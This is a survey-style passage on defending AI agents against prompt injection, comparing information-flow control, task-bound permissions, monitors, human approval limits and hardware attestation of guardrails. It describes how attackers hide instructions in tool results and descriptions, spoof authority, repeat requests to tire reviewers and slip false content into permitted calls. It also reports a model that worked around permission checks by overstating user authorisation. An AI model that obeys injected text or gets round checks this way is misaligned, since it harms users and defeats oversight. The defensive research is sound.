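AgentDojo is a 2024 benchmark that tests agents on simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It pairs user tasks with attack goals and hides the attacker's instructions in data that tools return. Costa and colleagues used 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, with injected text that named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to call.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The policy checks therefore provide the security guarantee, and the variables let the agent do more work without violating the policies.

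These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES and more against the basic planner. Some involved calls that the policies had blocked, and others were permitted actions, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. The researchers also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a particular place to visit. Such attacks involve no unauthorised call, but they could still mislead a user.

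The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result of zero therefore comes from a good test of the software, but it doesn't show whether an operator would label the right fields before an attack.

The table gives the average share of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages weight the four environments equally.

| Planner | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
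|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. But the basic planner did better on travel tasks because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing.

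Costa and colleagues also report that, with the checks off, FIDES reduced task completion by 6.3 points with o1. The drop was 23.7 points with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the second model. Protection requires the checks, however, and with them on, FIDES completed about 23 points fewer tasks than an unprotected basic planner with o1 and 34 fewer with GPT-4o.

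### The cost in unfinished tasks

This loss is the main objection to information-flow control. A better model can reduce it, as o1 did, but the policies themselves cause part of it. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may also have good reason to follow outside documentation.

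In February 2026, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, replied that such comparisons are unfair. Agents in real use often ask the user to approve any call with serious consequences. If an unprotected agent gets unlimited approvals, a protected agent should be able to ask for approval too. They therefore measure how much an agent can do with at most k approvals per task:

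TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (number of tasks)

The researchers also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies and makes it justify opening a variable. The table shows their AgentDojo results with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. TCR stands for task completion rate. The basic agent without labels needs approval for every consequential call, while an agent with label checks needs it only for calls that break a policy.

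| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

This is a good reply for organisations that would otherwise require approvals, but it doesn't help users who currently let their agents run without any. The measurements also use tasks with no attack and assume that the user approves every call needed to finish them.

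Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user doesn't notice it, endorsing the email also authorises that call. With separate approvals, the user would at least have seen the extra call.

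Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. No attacks succeeded, Prudentia needed no approvals, and with most models it completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. The user tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text. Summarising a discussion and acting on it would be a harder test.

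*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the command line, where a command's text may not reveal which files it will read or change. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, labels the command based on the data it actually reads, and holds back file changes until they pass the policy check. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee safety, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office-style tasks and 22.5 on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. Like FIDES, it trusts tool descriptions.

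A host could also assign labels less cautiously. When a model's reply inherits the label of its whole context, it picks up restrictions from text that had no effect on it. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep and tests a method that keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced a call. On AgentDojo, the method removed more label creep than any alternative and let no attack through an integrity policy. However, it preserved the labels for almost all attack-related data flows, not all, so a host relying on it would give up some certainty.

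### The cost of writing labels and policies

Someone also has to label the data and write the policies for information-flow control. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues wrote software around its tools to add them. They assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools. Two of the policies also check outgoing messages for untrusted links, because opening a link can send data to whoever controls the address.

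Some labels are easy to generate. A mail server can often confirm the sender's domain, and the address fields show who received a message. But a recipient may have shared the message more widely, so the inferred set of readers can be too small. A company could also run documents through an injection detector and mark those that pass as trusted. This would save work, but an attacker who fooled the detector would get a malicious document labeled as trusted.

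More detailed policies can allow more legitimate work, but they are also easier to get wrong. *SPA* (2026) notes that security then depends on whether each tool's policy is correct and complete. ContractGuard has much the same problem with its reference contracts.

### ToolFence and poisoned descriptions

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) generates a policy for each task from the user's request, so it also does not need to assume that tool descriptions are honest. In its threat model, the attacker can put text in tool results, files and tool descriptions, but cannot change the model, the user's request or the controller that checks calls.

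The host keeps two lists of tools. The agent sees one, which may include descriptions written by third parties. The other is a fixed list of reviewed tools that records each tool's kind of effect and sensitive arguments. A separate language model reads only the user's request and the reviewed list, and writes the permissions for the task. A poisoned description can therefore influence what the agent proposes but not the permissions.

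Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. ToolFence's permission allows one `send_money` call for $100, with the recipient taken from that file. If another message leads the agent to use a different account, the controller blocks the call because the account number did not come from the bill. FIDES's tested payment policy did not distinguish between these sources. ToolFence would still pay the wrong person if the attacker had changed the bill itself.

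The initial permissions may leave out a step the task needs. A second language model, the reviewer, can then approve an additional permission. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the reviewer cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. Removing the checks on arguments raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

The table shows attack success rates for an agent using Qwen3-max. Of the four benchmarks, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES only on AgentDojo.

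| Benchmark | Where the attack is | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memories | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| AgentLAB | Several records read over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

ToolFence completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, 2 percentage points less than the undefended agent. It took 1.63 times as long to run. Its drop in task completion was much smaller than FIDES's, although the models and test set-ups differed.

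The AgentLAB result shows a drawback of the added flexibility. An attacker can spread instructions across several records to make a harmful call look like a necessary step, and the reviewer may approve it. The reviewer and the model that writes the permissions are both in the trusted base, and both were GPT-4.1-mini in the tests. FIDES does not rely on a language model to decide whether a call is authorised.

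### PACE and the limits of reviewing tools in advance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, assume a still stronger attacker, who can write tool descriptions, MCP schemas and skills, and can adjust the attack after seeing how the defence responds. They argue that reviewing a tool before use cannot always establish whether it is safe. Suppose two versions of a mail skill have the same code, which always calls `send_email(body)`, but one instructs the model to fill in a fixed template and the other instructs it to copy in a password. Inspecting the code alone can't distinguish them.

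PACE therefore runs two checks just before each call. The first builds a graph of where the call's data came from and usually blocks the call if the graph has a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. The second compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request by fixed rules, without a language model.

The researchers' main proof concerns a strict version that never lets a call through if the path check blocks it. They tested a looser version, in which the permission check can overrule the path check. Their results suggest they did so because the strict rule against untrusted influence stopped the agent from completing many tasks here too. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, the path check alone reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. Adding permissions based on the user's request recovered most of the lost tasks, bringing completion to 67.2% in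 the full tested version.

Across three models, the tested version of PACE reduced the success rate of the most effective type of AgentDojo attack from 48–100% to 0–8.1%. On MCPTox, the corresponding rates fell from 33–87% to at most 2.7%. PACE was less effective against some attacks in InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where 30.8% still succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that used a language model to rewrite failed injections, with up to 50 attempts per target. The attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 targets when there was no defence and on none against PACE. But they chose only targets whose calls the user's request did not authorise. An adaptive attacker would have the best chance in the roughly 40% of AgentDojo's combinations of user task and attack goal where the attacker's calls pass PACE's authorisation check.

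### Comparing the three designs

| | FIDES | ToolFence | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can write | Data that tools return | Tool results, files and tool descriptions | Tool results, tool descriptions, schemas and skills |
| What makes a call acceptable | A trusted context or permitted readers | A permission from the user's request or the reviewer | A permission from the user's request |
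| What must be correct | Data labels, tool policies, descriptions and the tools' code | The reviewed tool list, the controller and two language models | Records of each tool's effects, data labels, the permission rules and the software that blocks calls |
| AgentDojo attack success | 0% | 0% | 0–8.1% |
| MCPTox attack success | Not tested | 6.1% and 7.2% on two models | 0–2.7% |

These rates can't be used to rank the designs, because the studies used different models, selections of attacks and ways of averaging. Comparisons within a single study can also mislead when researchers have to rebuild another team's defence. CaMeL, an earlier system that turns the user's request into a program and tracks data through it, stopped every AgentDojo attack in ToolFence's tests, but up to 36% of attacks got past it in PACE's tests.

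The results for FIDES conflict even more sharply. Kolluri and colleagues say it performs about as well as Prudentia on WASP, where no attack succeeded. In PACE's version of the test, between 24% and 40% of attacks succeeded against FIDES, more than against an agent with no defence. If FIDES had labelled the page text as untrusted and blocked every consequential call that text influenced, those attacks should have failed. The most likely explanation is that the two teams connected FIDES to the websites differently, perhaps by labelling different parts of a page or applying different policies to the browser's tools.

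## Monitors and human approval when the model is assumed to obey the attacker

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) tests thirteen defences against the same set of attackers, so its results are easier to compare than those for FIDES, ToolFence and PACE. Some of these defences are meant to keep the model from obeying injected text. Others are designed for a model that may obey it, and rely on a monitor, a human reviewer or both. A monitor is a gate that checks each call the model proposes.

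The test environment has 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools. Five tools read data, such as emails and web pages, and can bring in the attacker's text. The other seven change something, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or adjusting industrial equipment. Each call has a score from 0 to 10 for the harm it can do. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, changing an equipment setting 9, and sending confidential data outside 10. Scores of 8 or more count as severe.

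### The attackers and the trusted base

The study grades its attackers by strength.

- The naive attacker plants a plain instruction in data that the agent reads.
- The authority spoofer makes the instruction look as if it came from someone in charge.
- The obfuscating attacker disguises the instruction, or imitates the markers that separate data from instructions.
- The adaptive attacker makes up to 25 attempts, tries three versions of the arguments each time, and remembers which ones the defence blocked.
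- The compromised model always obeys. It tries every attack in the study's collection with every version of the arguments, and it can flood the reviewer with approval requests.

The compromised model, like the always-obedient program in Iyer and Babu's tests, shows the most that any attack in the collection could achieve against any model with a given monitor in place.

The trusted base consists of the monitor, its policy, the tools' code, the taint tracker and the channel a person uses to approve calls. The attacker works only through what the tools read. The study excludes denial of service, hidden channels for leaking data, and attacks on the trusted base. The taint tracker marks a whole session as tainted once the agent reads untrusted content, which is a much coarser form of the label tracking in FIDES.

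### One email through four monitors

Suppose the user asks the assistant to email a project summary to Eva, the user's manager. An injected message contains an instruction to send confidential mail to someone else, and the model proposes a call to `send_email`. The four monitors treat this call differently.

1. The tool allowlist checks only the tool's name. The task needs `send_email`, so the call runs.
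2. Simple argument checks also test the recipient against a general rule, such as "company addresses only".
3. Hardened argument checks apply the same kind of rule, but can handle arguments that the attacker has disguised.
4. Task-bound permissions allow only what this request needs, here an email to Eva. A further rule restricts where confidential data may go.

The table shows what each monitor would do with different versions of the call.

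| The proposed email | Allowlist | Simple checks | Hardened checks | Task-bound permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To an outsider | Runs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| To an outsider whose address is disguised | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| To a colleague the user did not name | Runs | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| To Eva, with a false summary | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 attack variants that would each do something unauthorised if not blocked, and counted how many each monitor would allow. They also simulated the compromised model on all 13 tasks.

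| Monitor | Variants admitted, out of 33 | Compromised model succeeds | Compromised model takes a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | 27 | 92% | 62% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 62% | 8% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 23% | 0% |

Simple checks admitted a third fewer variants than the allowlist but gave no extra protection against the compromised model. An attacker who tries every variant needs only one that works, so a check that stops most of them may provide very little protection.

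The variant counts come from running the monitors' actual code, so they don't depend on assumptions about how models or people behave, though they do depend on which attacks the researchers chose. The result for task-bound permissions also follows partly from the test's design. The permissions match the scoring program's list of authorised actions, so the monitor and the scorer necessarily use the same rule for who may receive an email.

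### Tests with two real models

The researchers then replaced the simulated model with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each defence in 156 attack episodes per model. In the table, "proposed" is the share of episodes in which the model proposed the attacker's call, and "executed" is the share in which the attacker's goal was carried out. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and the detector is the same model instructed to look for injections.

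| Defence | 1.5B proposed | 1.5B executed | 7B proposed | 7B executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool allowlist | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
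| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Task-bound permissions, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With task-bound permissions, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor allowed only 1.3% and 7.7%. This is the study's best evidence that a monitor can protect an agent whose model obeys the attacker.

Simple and hardened checks did equally well here because the models did not vary how they wrote the arguments. A test without an adaptive attacker would not have shown the difference between the two kinds of check.

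All the attacks that got past the strongest monitor were on one task, a report on pressure readings. Each of the 13 tasks had 12 episodes, for a total of 156. The larger model's 7.7% attack success rate equals 12 episodes, so the attack on that task succeeded every time. It succeeded twice against the smaller model. The success rate of attacks that can pass the monitor therefore still depends on the model.

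The strongest monitor did not reduce the amount of legitimate work the models completed. When there was no attack, the 7B model completed 99% of tasks with or without the monitor. The monitor raised the 1.5B model's completion rate from 50% to 71% by blocking unauthorised calls, which that model often made even without an attack.

### The simulated persistent attacker

The adaptive attacker results come from a simulation, not from attacks on a real model. The simulation assumes that warnings, spotlighting and detectors become less effective with every attempt. Under that assumption, an attacker with 25 attempts defeats all of them every time, while task-bound permissions hold the success rate to 8%.

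The assumption does not hold for the detector in the real-model data. Aljumaily and colleagues used the results of single attacks to estimate how often an attacker who chose the best type of injection would succeed within ten attempts.

| Defence | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 91% | 85% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 84% | 60% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 38% | 0% |

A warning is clearly weak against repetition, but the detector performed far better than the simulation predicted. However, the attacks were fixed, and none was written to fool the detector.

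The simulation also assumed that injections fall on a single scale of strength, with stronger ones working more often. But in a separate measurement on the 1.5B model, one type of injection succeeded in 50% of trials, while a type the researchers had ranked as stronger succeeded in 4%. Substituting the measured rates barely changes the predictions for the monitors, since a monitor's decision doesn't depend on why the model proposed a call.

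### Why approval alone fails against repeated requests

A person who approves calls can catch things that no rule anticipates. But if the model obeys the attacker, it can ask again after each refusal, and the attacker needs only one yes. If the reviewer misses a bad request with probability m, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses one bad request in ten would have a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten bad requests.

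Real reviewers probably get worse as requests pile up. The simulation gives a reviewer's chance of catching a bad request as

h = 0.9 · max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) · 0.93ᵏ

L, the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task, represents fatigue, and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. The researchers chose these numbers rather than measuring them on people.

With approval and taint tracking but no monitor, L was 0.6. The reviewer then has a 74% chance of catching the first bad request, 69% for the second and 64% for the third. The table compares this reviewer with one who never tires. The last column gives the simulation's own result when the host permits only that many requests per task.

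| Requests | Reviewer who always misses 10% | Reviewer who tires | Severe actions in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 17% |
| 2 | 19% | 49% | 37% |
| 4 | 34% | 81% | 73% |
| 8 | 57% | 99% | 98% |

The simulated rates are lower than those for the tiring reviewer at least partly because they count only severe actions. Without a limit, the compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode. Even with both fatigue and the effect of repeated requests switched off, it did so in 92.6% of episodes.

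An approval limit makes the host refuse automatically after a fixed number of requests in one task. The software counts the requests, so persuasive text cannot raise the limit. With one request allowed, the agent completed 95.4% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 99.5% without a limit. Allowing two requests nearly eliminated this loss but more than doubled the number of severe actions.

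A 17% chance of a severe action is still far too high for anything important. The limit also resets with each task, so an attacker who can plant text in many tasks gets a new allowance each time. The attacker could deliberately use up the allowance so that the host refuses a call the user wants, but the study's threat model excludes that case as denial of service.

### Approval behind a monitor

In the simulation, a reviewer who approves only severe calls adds nothing to task-bound permissions, because the monitor has already blocked every unauthorised severe call. Reviewing less serious calls in tainted sessions reduced the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and required about 0.57 review requests per ordinary task. Combined with a limit of one request, it reduced average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 out of 10.

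More review did not always make the system safer. When the researchers stopped asking the simulated reviewer to approve most of the severe calls but kept the review of tainted sessions, approval requests fell by about a third. Harm also fell slightly because the reviewer was less tired.

That saving is only safe behind a strong monitor. With the hardened argument checks instead, the same change raised the rate of severe actions from 1.7% to 7.7% when taint tracking failed completely. The taint tracker determined what the reviewer looked at, so its failure also disabled the review. An operator who wants fewer approval requests should first check which calls would run if the taint tracker marked nothing.

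### Harmful content inside a permitted call

The attack that passed every monitor did not need a forbidden tool, recipient or file. The user asked for a report on pressure readings, and the injected text made the agent write a false one. The monitor correctly confirmed that the agent was allowed to write that file. In the email example, Eva would receive the expected message, but with a wrong figure or a link to a fake login page in it.

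Stricter argument checks can't remove this problem, because the harm comes from the meaning of the text. A human reviewer can help only if they know the real pressure or open the original emails.

The study's harm score probably understates the danger, because it rates each call by the tool used, and writing a file scores only 3. Three such calls in 13 tasks would produce the average harm of 0.69 that remains under task-bound permissions. If an engineer relies on the report to decide whether a vessel is safe, a false reading could do more damage than many of the calls that score 9.

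### The case for relying on the model

A model that recognises injected text as out of place can stop a false report before anyone writes it. Such a model needs no policy and can work on requests that nobody anticipated. In the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting and the detector stopped all 156 attacks, while the strongest monitor let 12 through.

Recent models also resist injections much better than the ones in that study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a 99.79% success rate at resisting indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks selected by the testing company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

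Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), its system card shows that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next version's system card, notes further improvement against indirect injection.

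These rates may be acceptable for an assistant that handles a few emails from strangers each day. They also mean a monitor would seldom have to step in, so a user might reasonably ask whether policies are worth writing.

The answer depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, which is Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's own test, a thousand attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one. But OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra and to run the 99.79% test. The Gray Swan figure, which is much worse, is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment,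 not the probability of a real breach.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported that adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

If nothing checked a model's calls, the model would need to do more than resist injections. The commentary on Mythos 5.1 describes the model as relatively prone to accepting claims of authorisation it can't verify. It also describes the model working around broken permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

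Human approval raises a similar issue when the model decides when to ask for it. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a written policy on when to pause for confirmation. In deliberately confusing workplace tasks, the policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The policy is useful against honest mistakes, but a model that obeys an attacker may also skip asking for confirmation, so the host has to open the confirmation window itself to defend against that threat.

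The Qwen tests suggest using both approaches, because they fail on different attacks. With task-bound permissions, spotlighting and the detector together, none of the 312 attacks succeeded. This combination did not reduce the number of tasks the 7B model completed. The 1.5B model, however, completed only 44% of tasks, compared with 71% with the monitor alone, so a weak detector can substantially reduce task completion.

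### Where the permissions come from

In the simulation, gaps in the monitor's policy also increased the harm that the compromised model could do under task-bound permissions. The harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and to 3.21 when the chance was 60%. Human review reduced the harm but could not replace the missing rules.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose generating such rules from each request. Their gateway, a server that every call must pass through, turns the user's message into an intent certificate, which is a short-lived record of what the request permits. For the email to Eva, the certificate's main fields might look like this.

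| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request hash | Ties the certificate to this exact message |
| Allowed actions | Read, summarise, send on the user's behalf |
| Denied actions | Delete, export in bulk |
| Resource limits | Emails about the project |
| Effect limits | One message, to Eva |
| Confidence | 0.87 |
| Review | Ask the user before sending |
| Expiry | When the message has gone |

The certificate comes only from the user's own message. The agent may use attachments, web pages, tool results and the model's earlier replies when planning, but the gateway never derives permission from them.

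The gateway first hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover, much as Iyer and Babu's gate does, and then checks each call. For a certificate C, a tool t with arguments x, and an upper estimate ê of the call's effect, the call must satisfy

Class(t) ⊆ I⁺ ∧ Class(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅ ∧ B_R(x) ∧ B_E(ê)

I⁺ and I⁻ are the allowed and denied actions, and B_R and B_E test the resource and effect limits. If the user asks for an expense entry of 23.50 and the model proposes 2350, the model has chosen the right tool, but the call fails B_E. Hiding tools would not catch this mistake. In a small scripted test, hiding tools left two of seven unsafe requests able to run, while checking each call stopped all seven.

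Some requests need more than one certificate. If the user says "Find the duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate allows only reading. After the user picks a record, the gateway issues a second certificate for deletion that names that record.

Zhu and Wang separate two guarantees. The first is that a certificate can never allow more than the operator's fixed policy, even if an attacker has influenced the component that writes the certificate, because every call must pass both the certificate and the policy. The second, that the agent stays within the user's request, is harder because it requires a correct certificate and an estimate of each call's effect that is never too low.

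In Zhu and Wang's 306 trials with real language models, the combined system carried out no unsafe action, but in 9% to 27% of the tasks involving an attack or a mismatch, depending on the run, it accepted a draft that went beyond the request. A draft changes nothing until someone approves it, but Zhu and Wang count it as a failure because it puts an unauthorised action in front of a reviewer who may be tired. Their threat model includes an attacker who produces plausible drafts for this purpose. Tightening the certificates with extra rules removed these drafts, but the system then completed substantially less work.

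Much of the reason no unsafe actions occurred is also that the older system underneath already turned risky changes into drafts. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, that system carried out no unsafe actions even without certificates. The certificates helped by hiding unneeded tools and rejecting unjustified drafts. With certificates the researchers wrote by hand, 43% of harmless tasks finished without review, another 43% produced something for a person to check, and the rest led to a question for the user.

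Aljumaily and colleagues tested a monitor with correct permissions, which Zhu and Wang's results show are hard to obtain. The 1.3% and 7.7% from the Qwen tests are therefore closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect from automatically generated policies.

The user's request may not contain every detail that a call needs. If the user says "Find the quarterly report and send it to Alice", the agent has to search to learn the file's identifier. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, a system that lets tool results fill in details of something the user has already authorised, but not add a new action or recipient. SARA decides whether a call is authorised based on the user's request and a record of earlier calls that were authorised and succeeded. An address that first appeared in an injected instruction does not become acceptable just because a later result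 repeats it.

At most 0.63% of attacks succeeded in SARA's four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Unlike the monitors in the Qwen tests, SARA has to interpret text, and it can do so incorrectly. Its threat model also excludes a user who tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, since that user has let the document's author decide what the agent does.

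## Proof-of-Guardrail: hardware evidence of which code ran

A monitor protects a user who controls the host it runs on. But many people use agents that run on someone else's computer, such as a bot in a messaging app, and they cannot see whether the developer runs the advertised safety checks. Tool servers raise the same problem, because a host receives a server's definitions and results but not the program that produces them.

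Software alone cannot prove which code ran, because whoever controls a machine can change what its programs report. Haddadi (2026) notes that a compromised cloud operator with enough privileges can silently bypass an agent's software defences. Remote attestation takes its evidence from the hardware instead.

### From measurement to decision

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work into three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to send data. One party can be both verifier and relying party.

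1. The operator starts a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system.
2. The hardware or its firmware hashes the program's initial code and data. This hash, m, is the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for one use only.
4. The attester signs m and the nonce with a key that the hardware protects. It can include other data, such as a hash of the program's output.
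5. The verifier checks the signature against certificates from the chip manufacturer or cloud provider. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that m equals an expected value, m*.
6. The relying party accepts or refuses the attester.

Without the nonce, an attacker could record valid evidence, replace the program and send the old evidence again. Even with the nonce, the program could change just after the attester signs. The measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start, so a program can later download more code without changing m.

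### Proving that a guardrail ran

In March 2026, Jin and colleagues used this mechanism to let an agent's developer prove that a guardrail had run. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's tool calls or answers. The attacker is the developer, who may skip the guardrail or run a weakened copy. Users can't inspect the whole agent because developers want to keep their prompts and other details secret. Jin and colleagues assume that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which supplies the protected environment, measures the code correctly and protects the signing keys.

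The developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program, f, which handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls where it makes any. The machine loads and measures f, and only then does f load the private agent. When the user asks question x and gets response r, the signed document contains the measurement m of f and a second hash:

d = H(x, r)

The user can build f from its public source to find the expected m, and compute d from the conversation. If both match and the signature is valid, f produced that response to that question. The agent stays secret because m does not cover it.

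The researchers built a version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a bot on Telegram. In this version, d covers the response but not the question, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine "No" as the answer to a different question.

In the protected environment, the guardrails and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer. Producing the signed document added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the protected memory.

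Jin and colleagues also tested the check by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document, or the response itself. The check detected the change in all 210 trials. Correct code guarantees this result, as it does for Metere's refused tool names.

### What the proof leaves open

One of the two guardrails in the tests, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of those it flagged were safe. Each unsafe response it missed could carry a valid proof. Likewise, if a guardrail that checks tool calls fails to recognise an injection, the proof confirms only that the guardrail ran.

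Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can also search for inputs that get past the guardrail, which is easier because the guardrail's code must be public. A flaw in the wrapper could let the private agent run commands inside the protected environment and bypass the guardrail. They suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other text that the machine cannot execute. They also advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice, since few users can judge the code themselves.

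The tests also used outside services to run GPT-5.1, the agent's model, and Llama Guard, which the wrapper reached through a commercial service. The signed document shows that the wrapper was programmed to send text to that service and act on the reply, but not which model produced the reply.

### Attesting a tool server

In *ACLE-MCP*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply remote attestation to remote MCP servers. Their attacker can replace a server's program after the user has authorised the server, reuse old evidence, or route calls through an undeclared service. Their threat model excludes prompt injection and treats the host's own logic, the verifier, the component that issues permissions and a gate on the provider's side as trusted.

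Before a risky call, the verifier checks the server's current program. If the program passes, the host gets a lease, which is a short-lived permission for one call. The lease names the expected program, the tool, the limits on its arguments and the other services it may contact. The gate checks the lease immediately before the tool runs.

A signature on a tool definition is only the signer's statement, like Metere's clearance documents and ContractGuard's reference contracts. The table compares such a signature with remote attestation for the currency server.

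| What goes wrong | Signature on the definition | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder without the signing key edits the description | Detected | Detected if the description is part of the measured program |
| The operator replaces the code but keeps the definition | Not detected | Detected |
| The approved code has a hidden harmful function | Not detected | Not detected |
| A service that the server depends on changes | Not detected | Not detected |

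### A swapped server

The second row is the case that ETDI missed in the Daily Wallpaper example. With attestation, it could go like this.

1. A reviewer reads the currency server's source code, builds it and records the measurement m*.
2. The user authorises the server. The host connects, and the server's evidence matches m*.
3. An hour later, someone who controls the deployment replaces the program with one that also copies every argument to an outside address. The tool definition, its signature and the user's access token remain valid.
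4. The user asks for the value of 4,200 kroner. The verifier sends a new nonce, and the hardware returns a signed measurement m′ that differs from m*.
5. The verifier rejects the evidence, the host gets no lease, and the new program never receives the amount.

A check at step 2 alone would have missed the swap. Ding and colleagues varied how old a successful check could be when the call ran. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, their design blocked every simulated swap between check and call. With 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and with five seconds, none. The exact limits depend on the delays in the simulation, but an hour-old check is clearly weak evidence of which code is running now if the program can change in seconds.

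In their wider tests, the full design blocked all 190 attacks and let every legitimate call through. Without the attestation step and the link between lease and program, it blocked 160. In a separate set of agent tasks, the full design raised the 95th-percentile response time for normal calls from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. The main experiments simulated the hardware evidence, so they tested the gate's logic but not the overhead or reliability of real attestation.

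The gate's location is a larger weakness. If the attacker owns the currency server and controls the gate, they can let the replaced program run without a lease. Before the host sends anything, it then needs to be sure that its connection ends inside the measured program.

### An unchanged server that passes on an attack

Now suppose the currency server runs the audited build and gets its exchange rates from a remote service. An attacker takes over that service and adds a paragraph to its response, telling the assistant to forward the user's latest email.

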